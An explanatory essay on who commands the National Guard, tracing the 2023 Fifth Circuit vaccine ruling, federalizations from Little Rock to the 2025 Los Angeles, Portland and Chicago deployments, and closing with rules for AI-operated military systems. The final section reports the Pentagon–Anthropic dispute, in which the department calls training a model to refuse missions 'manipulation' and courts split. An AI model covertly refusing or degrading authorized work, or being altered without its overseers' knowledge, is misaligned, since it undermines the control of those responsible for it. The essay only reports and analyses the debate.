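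In June 2022 Judge Campbell Barker refused to block the order while the case continued. He thought that the government was only threatening to withhold federal pay, benefits and recognition, and that it could attach conditions to its own money. He also thought judges should be especially humble about military readiness.

Congress then ordered Austin to drop the requirement, which he did in January 2023. But he left open the possibility of punishing people who had refused the vaccine while the requirement was in force and had never asked for an exemption. More than 1,000 members of the Texas Guard were in that position, so the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that there was still a dispute to decide.

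### What the Fifth Circuit decided

The court ruled in June 2023 that the federal government could set readiness rules for Guard members outside federal service but could not punish them for breaking those rules. Judge Oldham wrote the opinion. Judge Don Willett joined its constitutional part, and Judge Carl Stewart agreed only with the result.

Oldham relied on clause 16, which lets Congress govern the militia only while it is in federal service. He treated courts-martial, discharge, exclusion from training and loss of pay as punishments, and he considered punishing troops part of governing them. He also reasoned that excluding soldiers from drills interfered with the states' separate power to train them.

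He gave two main reasons for reading "disciplining" as instruction and not punishment. The states train the militia "according to the discipline prescribed by Congress", and he thought it made little sense to train someone according to a set of punishments. He also argued that if Congress could punish militiamen under its power to discipline them, its power to govern them would add very little.

Oldham's second reason is the weaker one. Even if Congress could punish soldiers at home, it would still need the power to govern them before it could send them into battle or put them under a federal general. The government argued roughly this when it said that federal service gave it exclusive control of the Guard. Oldham replied that it was unclear what new power the government would gain, but this reply seems to undervalue command of the troops.

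He had a better argument from the clause just before the Militia Clauses. Clause 14 lets Congress make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the army and navy, and the Supreme Court had read this in the nineteenth century to include the power to define and punish military crimes. It would be odd if "governing" in Clause 16 did not include the same power.

The government also argued that its measures were merely consequences of failing to meet a standard. Oldham compared two unvaccinated soldiers who were equally ready to fight. One joined after the order ended and faced no penalty. The other had refused the vaccine while it was in force and might still lose his place. Only his disobedience set him apart, so Oldham concluded that the government wanted to punish him.

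This reasoning is convincing about the remaining threats against the Texas soldiers, but it does not show that every federal discharge is a punishment. The Army might remove a pilot from the Guard for failing eyesight without accusing him of any wrongdoing. While the vaccine order was in force, the government could plausibly have argued that discharging an unvaccinated soldier was not a punishment either. That argument became much harder to make after Austin withdrew the order.

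Barker had relied on *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), in which the Supreme Court rejected a request for a federal court to supervise the Ohio National Guard. Oldham thought Abbott was asking for much less. Abbott wanted the court to stop particular federal measures against soldiers under his command, which would not require a judge to run the Texas Guard. The distinction is fair, although deciding which standards the Army may enforce can still involve a court in military judgments.

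### King's answer to the court

Rufus King told the Convention that disciplining the militia had to involve penalties, which counts against the court's position. Oldham cites King's explanations of organizing and arming from the Convention's records but does not mention this remark, which King made in the same debate.

Oldham discusses George Mason, who read the clause as King did, but writes that Mason admitted this was a "strained construction". The passage in Oldham's footnote does not quite support that. Mason said he firmly believed that the power included punishment. He said only that the construction "might be thought" strained, and that Congress might well adopt it.

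The opinion also relies heavily on Henry Lee's reply to Mason, although Lee seems to have been talking only about organizing the militia. Oldham quotes him as saying "[the Organizing Clause] does not include the infliction of punishments", but Oldham supplied the words in brackets. Most of the other assurances Oldham cites from the convention concerned martial law, not ordinary fines.

There are still good reasons not to treat King's remark as decisive. Madison disagreed with him at the time, and the state conventions could not have relied on the exchange, because Madison's notes were not public until 1840. The government also gave Oldham no example of the United States punishing militiamen for poor training in the century after 1792.

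Oldham also argues that even if King was right that "disciplining" includes punishment, only the states can carry it out against soldiers who are not in federal service, because the states train and govern them. On this view, Congress could set a fine for missing drill, but a state would have to collect it.

This is more persuasive than his claim that disciplining has nothing to do with punishment, and it fits clause 16, in which Congress prescribes and the states carry out. But it does not fully answer King, who thought the power covered both penalties and the means of enforcing them. The current wording of section 501 does not settle the matter either. It refers to the Guard's "discipline, including training", which suggests that discipline is broader than training, but Congress wrote that long after 1787.

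### Cutting off the money

Abbott accepted that the federal government could withhold funds from Texas, so the court did not have to decide that question. Oldham's discussion suggests why the concession made sense. If the President cuts a state's funding, the governor remains in command and can either replace the money from the state's budget or decide which units and soldiers will go without. But a President who stops one soldier's pay has chosen whom to punish, which Oldham thought was the governor's job.

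Barker's opposing view is somewhat persuasive here, because it is strange that the federal government may stop paying for the entire Texas Guard but must keep paying a particular soldier who has refused its order. Oldham answered that the government cannot use a condition on federal money to get around another part of the Constitution. That argument works well against a court-martial, which is punishment on any ordinary view, but less well against a decision to stop a federal paycheck.

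Under Section 108 of Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the President can bar a state's Guard from some or all federal money if the state fails to comply with a requirement of that title, or a regulation under it, by a deadline the President sets. This could be a severe penalty because the federal government provides most of the Guard's funding.

A cut in federal funding may also be too large a penalty to use in most disputes. The federal government relies on these same soldiers as a reserve, so a cut that leaves them without equipment or training harms the President as well as the governor. A governor who refuses to punish 1,000 soldiers can reasonably doubt that the President will disable the whole state's Guard over it. A smaller cut is easier to threaten, but the state could more easily replace the lost money.

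The wording of section 108 may give governors another defense. Until 1994 the President could act when a state did not "comply with or enforce" a federal requirement. Congress then removed the words about enforcement. A governor could argue that the vaccine order applied to individual soldiers, and that refusing to punish them no longer counts as a failure by the state. The federal government could reply that a state that keeps unvaccinated soldiers is not complying. Oldham did not discuss the change.

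Abbott's concession also did not settle how large a cut could be. Oldham noted that Congress cannot use its spending power coercively, so a state facing the loss of all its Guard funding might have a constitutional objection that Abbott did not raise.

### After the ruling

The Fifth Circuit found that Abbott would probably win his constitutional argument and vacated Judge Barker's denial of a preliminary injunction. It did not grant the injunction itself, but sent the case back for Barker to consider whether Texas faced irreparable harm and whether an injunction would serve the public interest.

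That September, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the Speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The vaccine requirement had ended, no injunction was in force, and the ruling did not interfere with any current readiness policy. But the department said it still disagreed with the ruling and would challenge it in a future case if necessary.

The department argued that the military could withdraw recognition from Guard members who failed to meet readiness standards, or discharge them, without first calling them into federal service. It based this argument on each member's separate enlistment in the National Guard of the United States. It also doubted that the court had ruled on the constitutionality of the Title 32 sections on recognition and discharge.

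The department's argument is strong for the federal enlistment, because the Army presumably needs some way to remove unfit people from its own reserve. But under Title 32, a member who loses federal recognition also loses her place in the state's Guard. The U.S. Code's *Discharge of enlisted members* has the same rule for enlisted soldiers that section 324 has for officers. The department's theory therefore lets the federal government use a soldier's federal enlistment to end her state one. Oldham had little reason to examine this closely, because both sides had agreed that the Militia Clauses controlled the case.

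After Oldham's opinion sent the dispute back to Texas, the government indicated that it would not enforce the old vaccine order at all, even against people who had refused it in the past. The two sides agreed to end the case, and Barker dismissed it in January 2024 without a final ruling on the constitutional question, leaving Abbott free to sue again.

His soldiers escaped partly because Congress had repealed the requirement before the Fifth Circuit ruled. The court's decision gave the next governor a useful precedent, especially in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but it left in place the rules that the government had relied on. The text of Title 32 that the Government Publishing Office certified in February 2026 still allows federal recognition to be withdrawn and requires the Guard to discharge an officer who loses it.

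## When the President and a governor both claimed the Guard, 1957 to 2026

Governor Abbott kept command of his soldiers throughout the vaccine dispute, but several other governors have lost command of theirs when a President called their Guard into federal service over their objections. Each time, somebody had to decide whether the call was lawful, and the state-appointed officers had to decide whether to obey it.

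### Little Rock, Oxford and Tuscaloosa

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his state's Guard to turn nine Black students away from Central High School in Little Rock, which was due to desegregate under a plan that a federal court had approved. When a federal judge ordered him to stop, Faubus withdrew the Guard and left the students to face a mob. On September 24 President Eisenhower called the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, into federal service and sent in about 1,000 paratroopers from the regular army.

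The Arkansas officers accepted the change of command. Within weeks, soldiers from the force that had blocked the students were guarding them, and after the last paratroopers left in November, the Guard protected them alone until the end of the school year. It is less clear how well it did so, because some of the students later complained that the Guardsmen did less than the paratroopers to stop white pupils from tormenting them inside the school. If so, the Guardsmen were quietly withholding help, which a state's officers can do without disobeying anybody.

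Hamilton had asked in 1788 why a ruler with an army would bother with the militia. One reason for Eisenhower to call up the Guard in Little Rock was to stop Governor Faubus from using it. He did not have to rely on the Guard's obedience, because the paratroopers could have managed without it.

The officers faced a harder test in Mississippi. On September 30, 1962, President Kennedy called up the state's Guard after Governor Ross Barnett defied court orders to admit James Meredith, a Black air force veteran, to the University of Mississippi at Oxford. That night a mob attacked the federal marshals on campus, and two people died. The first soldiers to reach the marshals were about sixty Guardsmen from Oxford under Captain Murry Falkner. Rioters threw bricks at them, and a brick broke Falkner's arm.

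Hamilton and Edmund Randolph had argued that militiamen would not let a distant government use them against their own people. Falkner's men drove into a riot in their own town on the orders of a President their governor was defying, though many of them probably liked desegregation no more than the crowd did. This was one small unit on one night, but it is hard to think of a more demanding test of the argument.

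In June 1963 Governor George Wallace of Alabama stood in a doorway at the state university in Tuscaloosa to stop two Black students from registering. President Kennedy federalized the Alabama Guard, and one of its generals, Henry Graham, told Wallace it was his "sad duty" to ask him to step aside. Wallace made a short speech and left. Graham was the kind of influential officer Roger Sherman had wanted the states to appoint, and he used his influence for the President against the governor.

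Both Presidents relied on the Insurrection Act, the usual name for a group of laws descended from the militia acts of the 1790s and later acts of the Civil War and Reconstruction. It lets the President use the Guard or the regular army when resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when people are deprived of constitutional rights that their state will not protect. The President decides whether these conditions are met. In May 1963 Alabama asked the Supreme Court to stop Kennedy from preparing to use troops in Birmingham, and the Court refused because he had only prepared to use a power Congress had given him.

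But judges had already made much of the decision. In all three states the governor was obstructing desegregation that a federal court had ordered or approved, so there was little doubt that federal law was being resisted. The desegregation cases came close to meeting even the older requirement, which Congress dropped in 1795, that a judge notify the President of such resistance.

This limits what we can learn about the officers from the three episodes. When Falkner and Graham obeyed the President over their governors, they were also obeying the courts. A call whose own lawfulness was in doubt would be a better test.

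### The call to Los Angeles

In June 2025, President Trump took over part of the California Guard without the governor's permission. The National Guard Bureau said no President had done so in any state since 1965, according to NGAUS, the association that represents Guard officers. That year, President Johnson used the Alabama Guard to protect civil rights marchers on the road from Selma to Montgomery.

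Protests against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, began on June 6. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the facts the government relied on. Protesters threw concrete at federal officers and used large dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal garage. The next day a thrown object shattered a border officer's wrist, and a crowd trapped another officer in her vehicle. That evening Trump ordered at least 2,000 Guard members into federal service for 60 days to protect federal staff and buildings. Two days later the Secretary of Defense called up 2,000 more.

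Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act. He used section 12406 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, which descends from the militia laws of 1903 and 1908. As Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, sets out, it allows a call in three situations:

- a foreign invasion or the danger of one;
- a rebellion against the authority of the federal government, or the danger of one;
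- the President's being "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States".

Governor Gavin Newsom sued on June 9, 2025, arguing among other things that California needed these soldiers to fight forest fires and stop drug traffickers. Patrick Henry had predicted in 1788 that Congress would win if it and a state needed the militia at the same time, and in this case the federal government did win, at least for the time being. Judge Charles Breyer ordered the government on June 12 to return control of the Guard to Newsom, but the Ninth Circuit immediately suspended his order and on June 19 put it on hold for the length of the appeal.

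Three judges decided this unanimously: Mark Bennett and Eric Miller, both Trump appointees, and Jennifer Sung, a Biden appointee. They rejected the government's main argument, that no court could review the President's decision, but they thought the line of cases beginning with *Martin v. Mott* required them to be highly deferential. They asked only whether the President had a "colorable basis" for his decision, which roughly means facts from which an honest person could have reached it.

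The government could meet that test fairly easily, particularly because the judges read the third condition generously. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, later wrote that those judges had taken "unable" to mean "significantly impeded" and "regular forces" to mean federal officers (quoted in Reason, 2025). On this reading, a President could take over a state's Guard whenever a crowd seriously slowed down immigration agents. How far *Mott* should reach is also debatable, because Story was explaining why a private could not second-guess a call to resist an invasion, while here a governor was asking a judge about a protest.

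### Orders "through the governors"

Since 1908 Congress has required the President to send orders calling the Guard into federal service through the governor. The Secretary of Defense addressed his order to California's adjutant general, the officer who runs the state's Guard, with "Through: The Governor of California" in the heading. The adjutant general forwarded it to Governor Newsom. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), the federalized troops deployed in Los Angeles on June 8, the day after the order.

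Breyer held that the order had not gone through the governor because it was never sent to him. The three appeals judges thought the government had probably complied, because California law lets the adjutant general "issue all orders in the name of the Governor". They added that even if it had not, the mistake would not justify taking the whole force back from the President.

This reading leaves the governor very little power to resist a call. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut stopped a call by declining to pass it on. Newsom had no chance to do the same because the order went to an official who could act in his name. Breyer's reading would have given him notice and perhaps a few hours to object or go to court. California could try to restore that notice and time by changing its law so that only the governor can issue such an order. But under *Mott*, a governor who then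 withheld the order would still be delaying the President's own command.

The soldiers came mostly from a military police brigade and an infantry brigade, and they joined about 700 Marines in a task force under Major General Scott Sherman. NGAUS notes that Sherman was a Colorado Guard officer on the staff of the regular army's headquarters for North America. The Massachusetts justices had insisted in 1812 that only the President or militia officers could command militia in federal service. Sherman arguably satisfied their rule because he held a state commission, though from a different state than the soldiers he commanded.

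### Portland and Chicago

In the autumn Trump used the same statute to call 200 members of the Oregon Guard into federal service for 60 days to protect an ICE building in Portland, according to the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025). On October 4 Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked the order. The administration then started sending some of the California Guard troops it still controlled to Portland, and the next day she blocked that too, according to the California Attorney General's *Trump-Appointed Judge Blocks Trump's Unlawful Redeployment of California National Guard Troops* (2025).

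Critics of the Constitution had worried about this use of one state's militia in another. But the limit George Mason proposed in 1788 would not have helped Oregon, because it required consent only for service beyond an adjoining state, and Oregon borders California.

On October 20 a different panel of the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to suspend Immergut's order on the Oregon Guard, following the June decision on California. Judge Ryan Nelson would have gone further, writing that calls under section 12406 "are not reviewable by federal courts", according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit upholds stay of TRO blocking Trump's federalization of California Guard*. Judge Susan Graber dissented and accused her colleagues of relying on the administration's "fabrication or propaganda".

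Graber's accusation looks more credible in hindsight. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* reports that the decision rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. A court that defers to the President's view of the facts depends on the government to report them honestly, and here the government has a strong reason to make the situation sound bad.

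Other Ninth Circuit judges were uneasy too. On October 22 the court refused to have a larger panel rehear the California case, and Judge Ronald Gould dissented. Judge Jay Bybee, a conservative appointed by President George W. Bush, urged his colleagues to rehear the Oregon case and read the law differently. He thought nothing threatened the states' sovereignty more than "federal control over their domestic affairs". The court agreed to rehear the Oregon case, which vacated the October 20 decision.

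By then a similar dispute over Illinois was heading to the Supreme Court. The Seventh Circuit had found that the government had too little evidence even under the generous reading of the statute and with great deference to the President, so it did not need to decide what "regular forces" meant. The Supreme Court decided that question, at least provisionally, when it refused on December 23 to let the Illinois deployment go ahead. The vote was six to three, according to SFist's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Trump Must Return Control of National Guard* (2025).

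The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* adopted a reading that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, had proposed. It said "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not ICE agents or other civilian officers. On that reading, the President may call the Guard under the third condition only if he could not execute the laws even with the army. That condition can be met only where the army may lawfully execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the federal military for law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it, so the government had to identify some authority for using the army to enforce the law in Illinois, and it had not.

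The government claimed that the President has an inherent power to use troops to protect federal staff and buildings. It had long maintained that such protection does not violate the Posse Comitatus Act because it does not count as executing the laws. The majority thought that if this was right, protection could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406 either.

This makes the third condition nearly useless to a President facing a protest. He has to find a law that lets the army do police work, most obviously the Insurrection Act, which would let him call the Guard directly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that Presidents might now use regular troops to guard federal buildings where they would previously have used the Guard. A rule that protects governors' control of the Guard could therefore increase the reliance on regular troops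 that Mason had hoped the militia would prevent. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented, partly because they thought the Court was obstructing the protection of federal officers from potentially lethal attacks.

### California gets its Guard back

Trump had sent most of the Californians home over the summer but kept about 300 under federal command, and he renewed the call-up in August and October. On December 10 Breyer ruled that neither renewal met the statute's conditions, because Los Angeles had been calm for a long time and the local police could handle any protests (JURIST, *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*). The Ninth Circuit let Breyer's order end the deployment but suspended the part that returned the soldiers to Newsom.

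According to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025), the administration agreed after the Supreme Court's decision to let Breyer's order take effect during its appeal, and the appeals court lifted the suspension of the order on December 31. By then, part of the California Guard had been under federal command for almost seven months, whereas the act of 1795 had required no militiaman to serve more than three.

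On October 23, 2026, the same three judges ruled on the appeal over the original call. This time they split, with Sung and Miller deciding that Trump had probably acted illegally in June 2025. They found that the third condition had not been met, for the reasons the Supreme Court had given. The government also argued that Los Angeles had been in rebellion or in danger of it, which the judges had not needed to consider in 2025. Sung wrote that a rebellion is a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole. She acknowledged the violence in Los Angeles but thought it fell far short of that. She warned that the government's looser definitions would let a President call up troops against almost any resistance, including peaceful protest.

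Sung and Miller still allowed the President some deference. They held that his claim of a rebellion was not even "within a range of honest judgment", which is close to the test the court had used in June 2025. A deferential test can therefore restrain a President if the court first gives the statute's words a definite meaning. In June the judges had deferred to him on the facts and also accepted a broad reading of "regular forces", so almost any claim would have passed the test.

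On the constitutional questions, the majority held that the President has only the calling-forth power that Congress has delegated to him, so Trump had encroached on Congress's power by exceeding the statute. It also held that he had violated California's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The ruling helps governors because it confirms that an unlawful call injures the state itself. But it also makes a state's command of its Guard depend on the conditions Congress sets for a call, and Congress could widen them.

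Bennett dissented because he thought the court should not have ruled. The administration had asked to drop its appeal before the decision was issued, and courts normally allow that. *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that the majority refused because the two sides had already argued the case and the judges had begun preparing their decision. The majority also worried that parties could drop an appeal to avoid an unfavorable precedent and then raise the same arguments later, though it did not accuse the government of doing so. Bennett thought the Supreme Court's ruling had made a sweeping opinion unnecessary and that the constitutional questions could wait.

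Bennett's position is more conventional, and the soldiers had gone home ten months earlier. But a governor whose Guard is taken away needs a quick answer, and in California the first round of litigation took more than six months. If the government could drop its appeal each time, the next governor would have to start again with much less binding law, while the President already controlled the troops.

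The ruling concerns a preliminary order and binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit. Somin, a law professor who had criticized the court's June 2025 decision, welcomed the new ruling as a precedent but saw little immediate effect. By late October, there was no public sign of a further appeal.

### Troops from willing governors

A President who cannot call a state's Guard into federal service may still be able to use Guard soldiers on a federal mission, in Title 32 status, if their governor agrees. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to these soldiers because they are not in federal service. The table compares this route with the two statutes that let a President take command of the Guard.

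| | Insurrection Act | Section 12406 | Title 32 status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | The President | The President | The governor who sends the troops |
| That governor's consent | Not needed to enforce federal law or protect constitutional rights | Not needed, though the order must go through the governor | Needed |
| Main condition | Resistance that ordinary legal process cannot overcome, or a state's failure to protect rights | Invasion, rebellion or inability to execute the laws with the regular military | The federal government agrees to pay for the duty |
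| Example | Little Rock, 1957 | Los Angeles, 2025 | Out-of-state troops in Washington, D.C., from 2025 |

The President can most easily use willing governors' troops in Washington, because it has no governor to object. He commands the District of Columbia's own Guard even when it is not in federal service. In August 2025 Trump deployed it against crime, and several Republican governors, including those of West Virginia, South Carolina and Ohio, sent units to join it. The troops patrolled the streets, supported arrests and picked up litter. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026) reports that the force reached about 5,000 during the country's 250th anniversary celebrations and had fallen to about 2,900 by early October 2026. The Defense Department has extended the mission to January 2029 and signed a $292 million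 contract to house the troops in apartments.

The District sued, and in November 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favor. She accepted that the President could protect federal property and government functions, but held that he could not deploy the District's Guard for general crime control whenever he saw fit, or bring in troops from other states to do it. An appeals court suspended her ruling in December, partly because it thought the President might have a "unique power" in the capital.

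On October 14, 2026, three other judges heard the appeal and opened by asking the government whether the President's power had any limits. Its lawyer, Eric McArthur, answered that the President may call the Guard only to help the civil authorities, according to *أمريكا*, a report on the hearing in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That is a weak limit, since a President can describe almost any patrol as help. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked why a deployment under the President's control did not amount to federalization, which would make the Posse Comitatus Act apply. The court had apparently not ruled by late October, and the troops remain in place.

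William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse, told the Associated Press that the District's best argument rests on the law giving it home rule and that no broader federal principle would save its case. A state is better placed to resist another governor's troops, because a governor's authority over soldiers in Title 32 status comes from his own state and gives him no obvious right to police another. This probably explains why the administration relied on federalized troops for Portland and Chicago.

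The willing governors kept the command that the Militia Clauses leave to them, and any of them could have refused or brought the troops home, but they evidently wanted to help. The framers had discussed how a governor might protect the people of his own state from the federal government, but a governor who lends soldiers for use elsewhere answers to voters who don't live where those soldiers patrol.

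### Where the restraint came from

State-appointed officers did not restrain a President in any of these clashes. In 1957, 1962 and 1963 they enforced federal law against their own governors, and in 2025 California's officers carried out a federal call-up that an appeals court later found probably unlawful. Contrary to Hamilton's promise, officers since 1957 have obeyed whichever government had legal command of them at the time. Arkansas's officers obeyed Governor Faubus before September 24, 1957, and President Eisenhower after it.

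The officers' obedience does not show that they lacked courage or loyalty to their states. An officer in federal service who disobeys risks a federal court-martial, and the same government controls his federal recognition. In Los Angeles he would also have been defying an order that three judges had called probably lawful. The Supreme Court wrote *Mott* to stop soldiers from deciding for themselves whether such orders are lawful, and there are good reasons for that rule. But it means that anyone designing a restraint on the federal government cannot count on the officers to provide it.

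The governors could not keep control of their soldiers either. Newsom's main contribution was to sue, which he could do because he had commanded the California Guard before June 7. An unlawful call took that command from him, and a judge could order the government to return it. The District of Columbia had a harder time, partly because its mayor had never commanded its Guard. Illinois and Oregon quickly obtained orders against deployment. California obtained one within five days, but it did not take effect.

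Courts were able to restrain the President in 2025 and 2026 because they had a statute to enforce. Congress had written three conditions into section 12406, and the dispute was always about whether the facts met them. The Insurrection Act gives judges fewer limits to enforce, because it is worded in terms of what the President considers impracticable or necessary. The President did not rely on that Act when he called the Guard to Los Angeles, Portland or Chicago in 2025, so those cases did not settle how closely a court may review a decision to invoke it.

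## Who sets the rules and who commands AI-operated forces today

The disputes over Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago involved soldiers, who could have refused an order. In 2026 the US military also sent thousands of unmanned weapons to the Middle East, and some state Guards received or tested unmanned and AI-assisted equipment. The Militia Clauses apply to such equipment only when it belongs to the Guard. Otherwise, the rules for it come from statutes, a Defense Department directive, purchase contracts and the way developers train their models.

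### What the military has and what it plans to have

The Defense Department says it gave its Middle East command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*, 2026). These totals don't show how much of the equipment AI systems operate, because a drone can have a human pilot on the ground.

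In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same story, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the military quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human starts each action. It anticipates systems in which AI starts the action while a human monitors it, and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the doctrine is mostly about future systems, but the statement may no longer be true once those systems are in use.

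The Pentagon has not yet made its larger planned drone purchases. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that it intends to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of its second contest for makers of small drones.

On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) calls it a concept with a target date of October 1, 2027, which is more accurate than the account in the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, which treats the command as newly created. The President can set it up under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress might have to grant it the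 budget and buying powers Hegseth wants it to have.

For now, a small Pentagon office under Owen West recommends how the services should spend their money on autonomy, and the services still do most of the buying. Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders issued an internal memo with deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

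### Directive 3000.09 and Congress

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. According to the department's summary, the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Senior officials review autonomous weapons before the military may use them, but they can waive the review for urgent military need. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, criticizes the lack of transparency.

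Some weapons need no such review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the exemptions include systems that select and attack incoming objects, under an operator's supervision, to stop a sudden or massed attack on a base. The department's rules therefore allow weapons that pick targets without a human deciding on each one. That seems inconsistent with the official's statement to Bloomberg, unless the official meant a narrower class of AI.

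The directive has never clearly defined an "appropriate" level of judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to a more basic problem: people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. On June 5 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the department had apparently not published a new version.

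The directive binds everyone below the secretary of defense, but the secretary can rewrite it. Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, but neither requirement lets the committees block these decisions.

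The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would write the "appropriate" standard and the review process into law. Autonomous weapons would have to let operators intervene or take manual control, and record how they chose their targets. The department would have to log failures and near misses and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

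The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, which makes it more favorable to autonomous weapons than this list suggests. It assigns testing of the weapons to a Pentagon office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

None of this was law in late November, when the House and Senate were still negotiating the act. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate draft, is in line to chair the committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the negotiators drop his text, he can propose it again within weeks.

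Congress has more control over the money. The administration asked for $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster, to expand drone production. The Senate Appropriations Committee would rather fund autonomous systems through the annual budget, which requires the department to request money every year. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the committee's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them.

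### Who can change a model after delivery

A developer with access to a deployed AI model can change its behavior in a single update, and the people using it may not notice. This differs from the militia, where every officer could read the new drill when Congress changed it.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the new directive, Trump told the national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The official summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the government must approve such modifications in advance.

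A developer that wants to change a model therefore has to tell the federal government. The clause does not mention governors, Congress or the officer whose unit runs the model. It is an instruction to agencies, so it binds a developer only if the developer's contract includes the requirement.

The department has separate rules for software changes that its own programmers make with AI. Since September 8, a human has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help an investigator trace a fault.

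Manufacturers may still keep much of the practical control. Both chambers' versions of the 2027 act would give the services more freedom to fix their own equipment. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubts major changes will survive the negotiations.

### Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether an AI developer could restrict the military's use of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon had told officials to write "any lawful use" terms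 into AI contracts, and it demanded that Anthropic drop both limits.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic refused, and that on February 27 Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove it from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in department work.

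The department argues that if a company can train a model to refuse a mission, an unelected company has a say in whether the mission goes ahead. Anthropic answered that it had been open about its limits and enforced them in good faith. It later warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

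The courts split, partly because the department had used two statutes:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticizing it.
- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

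Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered contractually authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

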